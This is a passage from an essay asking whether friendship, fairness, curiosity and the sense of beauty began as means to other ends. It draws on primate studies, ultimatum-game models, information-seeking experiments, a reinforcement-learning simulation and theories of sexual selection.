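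According to *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, adults of both sexes with stronger social bonds lived longer. At any given age, males with strong bonds to females had a 28% lower risk of dying than males with weak ones. Biologists had previously explained these "friendships" as a way for males to gain a chance to mate later or to protect offspring.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Stronger social bonds do not always predict greater longevity* found that female blue monkeys with strong bonds survived better in some circumstances, but worse if their closest partners changed from year to year. The older claim that sociable baboon mothers lose fewer infants should not be treated as settled, because Creighton, Lerch and colleagues (2024) have reopened the question in *Re-evaluating the relationship between female social bonds and infant survival*. Some of the bonds that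 matter are also not friendships, such as those between daughters and their fathers in *Early-life paternal relationships predict adult female survival in wild baboons*.

These findings are all correlations, and healthier baboons may simply find it easier to form bonds. But the findings make it more credible that bonds helped primates survive, so that natural selection could favor bonding.

### Partners who can leave

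Fairness needs a separate explanation from friendship. Friends favour each other over outsiders, whereas a fair person may have to give something up to a stranger or even to someone they dislike. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain fairness by partner choice, meaning that individuals can choose whom they cooperate with and leave for someone better.

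The cleaner fish eats parasites off larger reef fish, which benefits both, but it can cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. A larger fish that is cheated swims off to another cleaner. It doesn't need to punish the cheat or care what happens to it.

Leaving also affects how partners divide what they produce. Suppose two foragers working together can collect 12 units of food a day, and each would collect 1 unit alone. In every pair, chance makes one forager the stronger bargainer, who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker forager has nobody else to work with, accepting any offer above 1 is better than refusing, so the stronger offers 2 and keeps 10.

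Now suppose that the weaker forager can leave and find a new partner, losing 1 unit's worth of time in the search. In the next pair this forager is as likely to be the stronger as the weaker, and so can expect

(10 + 2)/2 − 1 = 5

The weaker forager now does better by refusing an offer of 2, so the stronger has to offer 5 and keeps 7. If everyone starts dividing food this way, the average share is still 6 and the value of leaving is still 5, so the new division is stable. In general, if searching reduces a forager's gain by s, the weaker gets 6 − s and the stronger gets 6 + s, so the division becomes more equal as leaving gets easier.

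The same reasoning leads to unequal shares when people contribute unequally. Baumard and colleagues argue that someone who puts in three units of effort should get three times as much as someone who puts in one, since otherwise they could do better by taking the smaller role three times. Talented people should also get more, because they would produce more wherever they went.

Baumard and colleagues cite recent hunter-gatherers as evidence that human ancestors could leave their group. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people constantly join and leave camps, often to get away from a dispute. A Chenchu man in India known for selfishness or a bad temper might have found no group would keep him for long. People can also judge roughly who would make a good partner. In one study, 122 pupils from six school classes divided money anonymously and then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses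 were better than chance, and the more generous pupils tended to be friends with one another.

The theory accounts well for equal shares between people with equal prospects, but less well for how people treat those who have no other options. A forager with a bad leg and no other offers would get a poor deal in the model. Most people today would call it unfair to pay someone less because they can't leave. Either some other pressure also shaped the sense of fairness, or people apply it well beyond the situations in which it benefited them.

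### Wanting equality itself

A person might share equally only to keep their partners. To care about fairness as an end, they would have to mind an unequal division even when it cost them nothing else. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put such a concern into a utility function. For two people, i and j, who receive x_i and x_j, i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

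The number α measures how much person i dislikes having less than the other, and β how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and is below 1.

The standard test is the ultimatum game, which *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes. A proposer decides how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose that the proposer offers $2 out of $10, and that the responder has an α of 0.5:

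U(accept) = 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1

U(reject) = 0

This responder turns down $2 to avoid being $6 behind. They would accept $3, which gives a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and would go as low as $2.50. A responder with an α of zero would accept any positive amount. Equality is a separate term in this utility function, like the sister's life in Yudkowsky's penicillin example.

Real rejections don't prove that people have such a function, because a responder may want to hurt a greedy proposer more than to avoid inequality. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which adults rejected unequal offers more often when they came from a person than when they came from a computer, as one would expect if they were angry with the proposer. But they also rejected many of the computer's offers. Neither spite nor a dislike of having less than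 another person easily explains that, since nobody would have received the larger share.

### Capuchins and cucumbers

If fairness evolved to support cooperation, other cooperative animals might have some of it too. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys have some. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes their experiment, in which two monkeys in neighbouring cages could each exchange a token for food. They traded when both got cucumber, but when one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber. The data came from five monkeys, all female.

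The refusals are puzzling as a response to inequality because they increase it. The partner keeps its grape either way. If the cucumber is worth 1, the grape is worth 3, and the monkey has the same α of 0.5 as the human responder, accepting the cucumber gives it a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, while refusing gives it 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. A monkey that disliked inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense would therefore eat the cucumber. The refusal could still be a protest, but it could also be disappointment at seeing a grape and getting something worse.

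Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tried to separate these explanations. They requested the original data from 30 publications that used such tasks and obtained usable data from 23, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Some experiments included a condition in which the experimenter held up the better food but gave it to nobody, or put it in an empty cage. An animal that objects to unfair treatment should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food than when nobody does.

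Ritov and colleagues found no sign that inequity itself made animals refuse. Seeing better food raised the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.7, but whether a partner received that food made almost no further difference. Compared with equal treatment, animals refused somewhat more often when a partner did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and disappointment could explain it anyway. The researchers also found no significant effect of inequity when they analyzed chimpanzees and capuchins separately.

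The estimates for single species are imprecise, so there may still be a small effect in some of them. The analysis also leaves out most experiments on dogs, which count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. Researchers have often reported a reaction to unequal treatment in these experiments. But the capuchin experiment is no longer strong evidence that fairness is an old primate trait. This is something of a problem for partner choice, since even cleaner fish have clients that can leave. If leaving is enough to produce fair divisions, a sense of fairness should perhaps be more widespread. Humans may differ because they depend more on one another, or because they can keep track of who got what and what they might have got instead.

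### Children who turn down sweets

Human children do object to getting less. A 2015 study by the psychologist Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept or reject a division of sweets. If that child rejected it, neither child got any. In some trials the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others it was the reverse.

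In all seven societies, children came to reject a division that gave them one sweet and the other child four, by middle childhood at the latest. This is consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which accepting is worth 1 − 3α, where α is how strongly a child dislikes having less than the other. Any child with an α above one third should therefore refuse. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four have given something up to reject a division that gave them less than someone else.

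Fewer children rejected the division that favoured them. Older children did so in Canada, Uganda and the United States, but Blake and colleagues did not find this in the other four societies. These rejections are also much harder to explain with the formula. Accepting four sweets when the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, which is negative only if β is above 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is always below 1. These children gave up four sweets to stop someone else from being three behind, and the other child lost one sweet too. They may have been following a rule about equal shares, or trying not to look greedy.

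Children's dislike of getting less than others appears widely and fairly early, while a dislike of getting more seems to depend on where a child grows up. The first is what we would expect from anyone guarding their own interests, and it may not count as fairness by itself. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites evidence that children reject some unfavourable divisions out of spite.

### Why useful friends don't care about usefulness

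If friendship and fairness evolved because they brought benefits, there is good reason to expect that people don't practise them only for those benefits.

Baumard and colleagues imagine choosing between two partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so serves his own, while Ann respects them because she thinks it matters in itself. Sooner or later Bob will have a chance to gain by cheating, and he is more likely than Ann to take it. Anyone who can tell them apart should therefore choose Ann. If enough people can, Ann will have better partners than Bob, and selection will favour people like her.

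Trivers had already suggested that selection might favour distrust of people who help without feeling generosity or guilt, because the calculation that leads them to help now could lead them to cheat later. The banker's paradox makes the case for friendship even stronger. If Bob cared only about how useful his friend was, he might be an excellent companion for years, but he would leave when the friend fell seriously ill and became a poor investment. Only someone who cares about the friend apart from any return can be relied on to stay, which makes such a person much more useful to have.

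The argument depends on people being able to recognise sincerity. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues about a hospital administrator who has to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People thought well of an administrator who quickly chose the boy. They were outraged by one who took a long time, even if he chose the boy. His hesitation showed that he was weighing the boy's life against the money. People also gossip, so a single lapse can damage someone's standing with a whole community.

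Bob's policy can be risky. Suppose he gains 2 units whenever he cheats unseen, but he is wrong about being unseen one time in twenty, and he loses 60 units of future cooperation when he is discovered. Each attempt then loses him 60/20 = 3 units on average, which is more than he gains, so he would do better never to consider cheating.

A cleverer Bob could make this calculation himself and behave honestly for as long as it favoured honesty. He could also learn to act like Ann. The argument works only to the extent that faking concern is harder or more error-prone than having it. That seems likely, but only to a degree. The pupils who guessed their classmates' choices did better than chance but made mistakes, and Baumard and colleagues point out that some sociopaths are very good at dealing with people. We should therefore expect a population with much sincere concern, some successful fraud,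 and many people who are sincere but also behave better when watched. This is roughly what we find, and it agrees with Batson's experiments on empathy.

Friendship isn't completely unconditional either. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to drop a friend who refused to help in a crisis when they could easily have helped. But a person who does this is reacting to learning that the friend doesn't care about them, which is different from dropping a friend who has become too ill to be of use. Likewise, someone may leave a husband because he is cruel, even if they never loved him as a means of avoiding cruelty.

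### What kind of beginning was it?

Friendship and fairness probably began as means in the evolutionary sense. There is better evidence that they brought some benefit than that they brought any particular one, and much of the evidence on fairness comes from models. An origin filter that used this sense would discard both values. It would also fail by its own standard, because someone who stopped caring about friends and pursued the benefits directly would become like Bob and have fewer people to rely on when ill.

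The deliberate sense is more complicated, because Baumard and colleagues propose that fairness evolved in two steps. Individuals first divided things equally out of self-interested calculation, and selection later favoured those who cared about fairness for its own sake. If this is right, some of our ancestors adopted fair dealing as a means. But a child born after the second step could care about fairness without having made the calculation. An origin filter for deliberate means would have to discard the child's concern because of an ancestor's reasoning, and it is hard to see why that reasoning should matter to the child.

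Some friendships do begin as a deliberate means to something else within one lifetime. A new employee might cultivate a colleague who can help with a promotion and grow fond of them. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people who deal with each other repeatedly in business often want to turn the relationship into "something 'more'". The love of money that Mill describes develops in the same way, but few people regret a friendship that began like this. The filter would remove the employee's friendship and keep one that began by chance on a train, even if the friends in both cases would now do the same for each other.

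Whether the two values began as means in the learned sense is less clear. Tooby and Cosmides note that people often take a deep liking to someone at first meeting, before either has done the other a favour. But many friendships grow over years of enjoyable company, and that enjoyment may have taught each friend to value the other. As for fairness, Blake and colleagues found that societies differ in whether children object to getting more than their share, which suggests that learning plays a large part. These differences don't show whether the children learned to object because fairness brought them rewards or by copying the adults around them.

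## Did curiosity begin as a means to useful knowledge?

Decision theory gives a way to calculate how much a piece of information is worth to someone who wants only its practical benefits, which is hard to do for a friend. If people or animals give up more than that amount for an answer, they probably want something besides its usefulness.

### What an answer is worth to a planner

Suppose a forager knows that there is fruit worth 10 units in one of two valleys, and has time to visit only one. The probability that it is in the northern valley is 0.7, so going north has an expected utility of 7. If he could find out first, he would always choose the right valley and get 10. The value of the information is the difference:

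EU(choose after finding out) − EU(choose now) = 10 − 7 = 3

He should climb a hill to look if the climb costs him less than 3 units.

News that wouldn't change his choice is worth nothing to him. A rumour that would move the probability to either 0.6 or 0.8 is useless, since he would go north either way. Complete information is just as useless if it comes too late. Suppose he has already sent his son north, and the boy will be back at dusk with or without fruit. A neighbour who has seen the valley offers to tell the father at noon. The father can expect 7 units of fruit whether he listens or not, so if fruit is all he cares about, he should not give up any of it to hear the news early.

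### Paying for answers that change nothing

Monkeys do give up water for such news. In a 2015 experiment, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues let rhesus macaques choose between two gambles on a screen, where the height of a coloured column showed how much water each could win. One gamble told the monkey at once whether it had won, while the other made it wait. The water came no sooner either way, so a planner that wanted only water would not have accepted a smaller prize to find out early. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys consistently chose to find out early, even when the prize was up to 25% smaller.

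Rats do something similar. In *Paradoxical choice in rats*, Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik found that rats gave up as much as 20% of their potential rewards for early news they couldn't use, but switched to the other option when they would have lost 60%. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews many such experiments. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields only a fifth as much food, while goldfish have shown no preference for it.

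People will risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people short films of magic tricks. After each film, participants rated how curious they were about how the trick worked, then saw a wheel of fortune and decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might learn the secret after the experiment. If they lost, they could expect electric shocks, which the researchers had set beforehand at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful. The displayed chance of losing ranged from one in six to five in six. Other trials offered food instead of secrets, and participants had gone at least two hours without eating.

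Participants gambled less often when the risk of shocks was higher, and more often when they were more curious. A one-unit rise in curiosity in the researchers' statistical model multiplied the odds of accepting a gamble by about 3.2. The figure for appetite was 3.1. To test whether curious people simply thought they were more likely to win, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 participants to estimate their chances on each trial. Curiosity had no detectable effect on the estimates, but it again predicted who would gamble.

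In two further experiments, with 61 people in a brain scanner, the striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether it involved food, magic tricks or trivia questions. This suggests that the brain handles a wanted answer much as it handles wanted food. It doesn't show how answers came to be rewarding, because the striatum also responds to things people have learned to want, such as money.

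The secret of a magic trick isn't strictly useless, because someone could use it to impress friends. The shocks were also mild, and nobody actually received any, although most of the people the researchers asked had expected them. The monkeys are a clearer case of wanting an answer beyond its use, because they couldn't change how much water they got. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, found that people and monkeys weigh such information against rewards in strikingly similar ways, so the desire for it is less likely to be a quirk of human culture.

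### Why a limited learner does better with curiosity

Ancestors who were curious may have left more descendants than those who looked for information only when they could see a use for it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated simple learning agents to study when this would happen. Each agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. Its fitness is a separate number that represents reproductive success and need not play any part in its learning.

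The researchers treated evolution as a search for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness. They tried many reward functions, let agents learn from each one over whole lifetimes in varied environments, and averaged the fitness that resulted. The best reward function, r*, is

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one agent's life while it learns from a given reward function r, F(h) is the fitness the agent achieves in that life, and E is the average over environments and lives. "Argmax" means the r with the highest average fitness.

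r* should reward fitness alone if the agent has enough time and a good enough picture of its world to work out what increases fitness. An agent that lacks these can do better with other rewards.

In one simulation, a bird lives on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, but the bird can't see the worm until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The bird builds a model of its world from experience and plans with it, but the model is seriously flawed because it ignores which corridors the bird has just found empty. It includes only the bird's current position, whether the bird is hungry and whether there is a worm on its square.

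Singh and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part was

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action the bird took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The researchers then varied the weights on the two parts and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments:

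| Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in its life. Its flawed model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck there. With no reward, it moved at random and did far better. The best reward function gave most of its weight to novelty, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. It also needed a small reward for eating, because without it the bird would have eaten worms only by accident.

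The researchers chose a world where constant searching helps, a bird that can't remember where it has searched, and a novelty reward that makes up for its lack of memory. A bird with a better memory would presumably gain less from the reward. We therefore can't infer from the simulation how large an advantage curiosity gave our ancestors, or whether it gave them any. But real animals also have short lives, imperfect memories and poor models of the world, so the general point very likely applies to them.

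The simulation also shows how something can be useful in origin without ever having been a means in anyone's mind. The bird was rewarded for both novelty and food from the start, and it had no information about how one led to the other. If the worms disappeared for good, the bird would find novelty as rewarding as before, whereas the driver in Yudkowsky's example had no use for the car keys once the chocolate was gone. The researchers wanted a high score, but the bird didn't explore for their sake, just as the couple in the earlier example didn't love each other for the sake of the merger.

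This agrees with Yudkowsky's account of why selection built many separate rewards. It also makes it hard to justify keeping more basic pleasures while discarding curiosity on the grounds that it evolved for its usefulness. Singh and colleagues see only a difference of degree between rewards for play and exploration and rewards for food or sex. Sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only tend to lead to it.

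### Could people learn curiosity because answers pay?

Curiosity might instead be a learned value. A child finds biscuits by opening cupboards and gets help by asking questions. After enough of these rewards, the child might want to look and ask even with nothing to gain, much as Mill's lover of money came to want money for its own sake. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a general theory of this sort, in which all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them.

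Singh and colleagues explain why most psychologists rejected this account of curiosity. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar place than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them. Babies start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it brings benefits. Exploring also stays rewarding without any further connection to food, unlike a learned signal for food, which loses its appeal if food stops following it.

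This last argument is weaker for human adults, who get useful answers to their questions every day, so the association never fades. The evidence from infants is harder to explain by association. According to *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, human infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex, and adults are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately unsure of the answer. Learners can expect to gain most at this middle level, since there is little to learn from what is already obvious or too complicated to follow. It would be surprising if infants had learned such a useful preference from the few rewards that exploring had brought them.

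Learning could still explain the experiments on early news. If a light always comes before food, an animal may come to like the light. The informative gamble sometimes produces this good-news light and sometimes a bad-news light. If the animal mostly ignores the bad-news light, it will find the informative gamble more attractive overall. It would then be seeking good news rather than information as such. This seems to fit pigeons fairly well, as they don't appear to seek signals that announce only bad outcomes.

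The good-news theory fits rats less well. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2023) points out that if good-news signals were the whole explanation, animals would prefer the informative option only when it included a noticeable one. Yet Ajuwon and colleagues report that rats preferred it even without one. Goldfish are a different problem for the theory. They can learn that a signal predicts food, and in the experiment they learned how the two options worked, but they still didn't prefer the informative one. In monkeys, both motives seem to operate. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* describes an experiment in which monkeys were free to look at signals but got no reward for looking. Where they looked depended both on how uncertain they were and on how strongly they associated the signals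 with reward.

Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2015 that the starlings accepted a fifth of the food because they follow a foraging rule that works well in the wild but not in the experiment. In the wild, a bird that finds out early that there is nothing to eat can look elsewhere, but in the laboratory it has to wait for the next trial. If so, the starlings may have no interest in information for its own sake, and their behaviour is weak evidence of curiosity. The rule would still be a product of selection, and no starling would need to have worked out that finding out early saves time.

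Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, compared several theories of what such preferences are good for. They found that the value people and animals place on unusable information is well suited to solving several problems that natural environments pose at the same time. This strengthens the case that curiosity is useful, but it doesn't settle how much of it each individual learns, because learning could also fit a preference to its surroundings. Experiments on young animals would help, since a learned preference should start weak and grow as answers prove useful. Ajuwon and colleagues note that almost nobody has studied how the preference develops, and suggest studying cuttlefish, which live for only about two years.

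The evidence so far favours an innate tendency to explore, which would mean that curiosity began as a means through evolution rather than through learning. Experience probably has much more influence on what a person is curious about than on the tendency itself. A medical student may learn anatomy only to pass an exam, become absorbed in it, and still read about it long after retiring. A filter that removes values that began as deliberate means would remove that interest, along with the employee's friendship with a useful colleague, but would keep a toddler's interest in what is under the sofa.

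## Did the sense of beauty evolve for a use, or by accident?

Friends help each other and curious people find things out, but it is harder to say what anyone gains by admiring a sunset. If the sense of beauty never helped anyone survive or reproduce, premise 1 fails for it even in the evolutionary sense. Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century, at first about birds, over whether a taste for beauty must be useful to evolve.

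### Darwin and Wallace on ornament

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that male birds such as the peacock evolved their ornaments because generations of females preferred the more beautiful males. He credited the females with a "taste for the beautiful", and he did not think this taste had to be useful. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, quote his view that nobody could explain why some colours or flavours please.

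Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, came to reject this. He argued that so few young birds survive each year that the survivors must be the healthiest and most vigorous. He concluded that female preference makes no difference, because the most ornamented males either die regardless of it or are vigorous enough to succeed without it. But he overlooked that a male can die somewhat younger and still leave more young by mating much more often. Wallace's other idea, that ornament is an outward sign of vigour, has lasted. Davis and Arnocky find that most research in evolutionary psychology follows it in assuming that people find a feature attractive because it indicates health, fertility or an ability to provide for children.

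### Ornaments as honest signals

An ornament is a good guide to a male's health only if unhealthy males can't fake it. In the 1970s the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that wasteful ornaments meet this condition. Suppose a long tail wins a male enough extra matings to father 3 more young, but also makes him easier to catch. If the danger means 2 fewer young on average for a healthy male and 5 fewer for a sickly one, only the healthy male gains by growing the tail. Females who prefer long tails then get healthy mates, and their young may inherit the father's good health. On this account the females' taste has an evolutionary function, just as a mother's love for her baby does.

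Zahavi used the peacock as his example, and the evidence on peacocks is mixed. In some studies, males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, were healthier and had larger young that survived better. But Davis and Arnocky also cite evidence that the number of eyespots varies too little among feral peacocks to explain why some mate more than others. The train doesn't seem to hinder the birds' movement, and most mammals that hunt birds can't see its colours well. If the train is only a slight handicap, it isn't the kind of signal Zahavi had in mind.

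His theory is also hard to refute. Males may need to be healthy to sustain an ornament, but growing it may make them less healthy, so a researcher can count almost any relation between ornament and health as support.

### How a preference can spread without a benefit

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described a process by which females' mating preferences can evolve even though they bring females neither healthier mates nor healthier young.

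Suppose one gene determines the length of a male bird's tail and another determines a female's taste in mates. Half of the birds carry the long-tail version of the first gene. Half carry a version of the second that makes females mate only with long-tailed males. At the start, birds with one of these versions are no more likely than other birds to have the other. Both sexes carry both genes, and each chick inherits each gene from either parent at random. Long tails don't affect survival, and every female raises the same number of chicks.

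In the first generation, choosy females mate with long-tailed males and the others mate at random. The chicks of choosy mothers tend to inherit the preference from their mother and the long tail from their father. As a result, about 69% of the chicks with the preference gene also have the long-tail gene, compared with 56% of the chicks without the preference gene. The two genes are now correlated, although neither affects the other.

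When these chicks grow up, long-tailed males again get more than their share of matings. Since 55% of them carry the preference gene, compared with 50% of all birds, they spread that gene along with their tails:

| | Start | After one generation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with the long-tail gene | 50% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Birds with the preference gene | 50% | 50% | 51.25% |

The females' preference for long tails becomes more common even though choosy females raise no more chicks than other females. As the preference spreads, long tails give males a greater advantage, which spreads the preference further.

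In the early 1980s, Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick worked out the mathematics, including the case where long tails shorten males' lives. For a given strength of female preference, there is a tail length at which the extra matings exactly make up for the earlier deaths. All males then leave the same number of young on average, and selection favours neither a stronger nor a weaker preference. If unusually many choosy females happen to breed one year, the preference shifts, and tails evolve towards a new balance. A population can therefore drift along a line of balance points.

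Whether it stays near the line depends on two quantities. Let G be the genetic variance in the ornament, and B the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how closely they are linked. When mate choice changes the average ornament by Δz, it changes the average preference by

Δy = (B / G) × Δz

If tails grow by 1 cm and B/G is 0.3, the tail length that females prefer grows by 0.3 cm, so tails gradually catch up. If B/G is 1.5, the preferred length grows by 1.5 cm, so tails fall further behind as they grow. This is Fisher's runaway process, which continues until longer tails reduce survival enough to stop it.

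In *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences*, Harper and Zietsch (2025) simulated populations of 300 agents who chose partners over 100 generations. Traits and preferences became genetically correlated even when every couple had the same number of offspring, but not when preferences weren't heritable. The model is deliberately simple, but they also cite twin data showing these correlations in people for traits including height, hair colour, creativity and religiosity.

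### Should biologists assume that a taste is useless?

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick process as the null model of mate choice, the explanation they accept until evidence rules it out. The process requires only mate choice and some heritable variation in ornaments and preferences. Explanations like Zahavi's also require that the preference bring a benefit, and Prum wants evidence of that benefit before anyone accepts them.

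Critics reply that Fisher's process requires preferences to be heritable and genetically correlated with a particular ornament. Biologists can test both requirements, so the process looks more like one hypothesis among several than a neutral starting point. In a review quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *A critical review of Prum’s “The Evolution of Beauty” in Evolution* (2018), Patricelli, Hebets and Mendelson object to Prum's reliance on a single explanation for all beauty in nature.

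The correlation that Fisher's process requires seems to be common but weak. In *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, Roff (2025) reports that 63% of 43 studies detected it, but estimates of its size range only from about 0.05 to 0.21. Roff also bred sand crickets for eleven generations, mating females with the males they preferred in some lines and with random males in others. Females strongly favoured males that spent more time calling, but calling time did not increase, because selection on genetically correlated features of the song cancelled the effect. The females' preference weakened in the lines with random mating.

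The process got further in guppies. *What do orange spots reveal about male (and female) guppies?* found that breeding for the area of males' orange spots also changed females' preferences. However, the spots were not genetically linked in the same way to males' success in competing to reproduce, which may limit any runaway.

Prum's rule is a useful guard against assuming that every taste has a purpose. But failing to find a benefit is weak evidence that there was none, especially if the benefit would have been small.

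### A taste older than the ornament

Females may also like an ornament because their senses already responded to features like it. The biologist Michael Ryan developed this idea, known as sensory bias, through his work on túngara frogs. Males attract females with a whine and can add one to seven short bursts called chucks, according to *Development of Communication Behaviour*. *Cadences of the collective* reports that females find calls with chucks five times as attractive.

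Males of most related species only whine. Ryan and Stanley Rand added chucks to recorded whines from one of these species, and its females preferred the altered calls, even though their own males never make chucks. This suggests that the preference for chucks evolved before the chucks did.

Females are not very particular about how a chuck sounds either. Natural chucks are mostly high-pitched, but *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports that an artificial chuck with only lower frequencies can produce the same preference. Some researchers therefore proposed that females favour calls with more total sound energy. But none of the eleven brain regions examined responded more to the whine with chucks than to the whine alone, so it is still unclear how the preference works.

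If the females' ears evolved for other purposes, their liking for chucks began as a by-product of something else that selection favoured. Selection could still have strengthened the liking later.

### Birdsong and faces

One explanation is unlikely to cover everything people find beautiful. ArtsHub's *Why do we find certain things beautiful?* (2026), a review of a psychologist's new book, raises the same doubt. The case that the sense of beauty is a by-product is strongest for the pleasure people take in signals meant for other species.

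James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, played 110 pairs of animal sounds to 4,196 people online and asked which sound in each pair they liked more. The sounds came from 16 species, and earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. People agreed with the animals 56.4% of the time where the animals' preference was at least two to one, and 59.5% of the time where it was at least three to one. Guessing would give 50%. People shared the frogs' liking for extra sounds such as chucks, but unlike zebra finches, they preferred the songs of males that had grown up without a tutor.

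The overlap is small but needs explaining, since liking a frog's call never helped a human ancestor find a mate. In UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?*, Ryan, one of the researchers, attributes the overlap to features of hearing that people share with other animals. James told Jackie Flynn Mogensen of *Scientific American* that the signals were "never designed to attract humans specifically".

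A taste for certain human faces is much more likely to have had a use, because it affects whom people have children with. If attractive faces reliably signal health, people who have them should be healthier. Davis and Arnocky report that studies of this conflict. In one study, men with more masculine faces had fewer respiratory illnesses. In another, such men had been healthier in the past but reported worse health over the next ten weeks. People's liking for masculine faces also varies a great deal between cultures, which is harder to explain if it evolved to detect good health everywhere.

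Researchers have studied symmetry even more, as a sign that disease and harmful mutations did little to disturb a body's development. But a review of 40 meta-analyses, covering many species, found very small effects and concluded that publication bias could account for about a fifth of the findings. Davis and Arnocky find little compelling evidence that an attractive face reliably indicates a strong immune system.

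Weak evidence for honest signals doesn't show that a runaway process occurred in people. *Why humans evolved blue eyes* proposes that blue eyes evolved through such a process and compares them to the peacock's tail, but it presents this as a hypothesis and lists predictions that could refute it.

### Landscapes

The savanna hypothesis, associated with the ecologist Gordon Orians, holds that people like open grassland with scattered trees because early humans did well there. They could find food there and see predators from far away, so those drawn to such places would have settled in better habitats.

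In 1982 John Balling and John Falk showed photographs of five kinds of landscape to Americans aged eight to over seventy, and asked how much they would like to live in or visit each. Eight-year-olds liked savanna best, though few if any of them would have seen one. Older participants liked savanna and the more familiar forests about equally. Balling and Falk suggested that people are born with a liking for savanna, which experience then modifies. They later found that people in Nigeria's rainforest belt liked savanna too. But when Ke-Tsung Han compared six kinds of landscape in 2007, students in Texas favoured tundra and coniferous forest, and rated grassland near the bottom.

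An eight-year-old might like a picture of savanna because it looks like a park, so the original result is weak evidence of an inborn taste for savanna. A broader liking for water, greenery and a clear view is more plausible, and it would have been at least as useful.

### Music

The psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake in *How the Mind Works* (1997). People evolved tastes for sugar and fat, and then invented cheesecake, which has unusually large amounts of both. Pinker thought that music similarly gives pleasure by stimulating abilities that evolved for other things, such as understanding speech and recognising emotion in a voice.

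In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two proposals about the function of music. One, by Patrick Savage and colleagues, argued that making music together bonds people socially, and can bond larger groups than grooming or conversation can. They suggested that music could have started as a cultural invention, and that selection could then have favoured people who responded more strongly to it.

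Samuel Mehr and colleagues, by contrast, doubted that bonding could explain why music exists, since people have other ways to bond. They proposed that music evolved as a credible signal, one that is hard to fake. A group that sings and dances in time must have practised together, which shows rivals and possible allies that its members cooperate well. A parent who sings to a baby shows that they are nearby and paying attention, since it is hard to sing while talking to someone else.

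Singing does calm babies. American infants relaxed more when they heard lullabies from unfamiliar societies than when they heard other songs from those societies. In a 2025 trial by Eun Cho, Mehr and colleagues, researchers encouraged parents to sing more, and the parents then reported that their babies were in better moods. But these results don't show that singing evolved for this purpose, because things that didn't evolve to improve people's moods, such as cheesecake, can still improve them.

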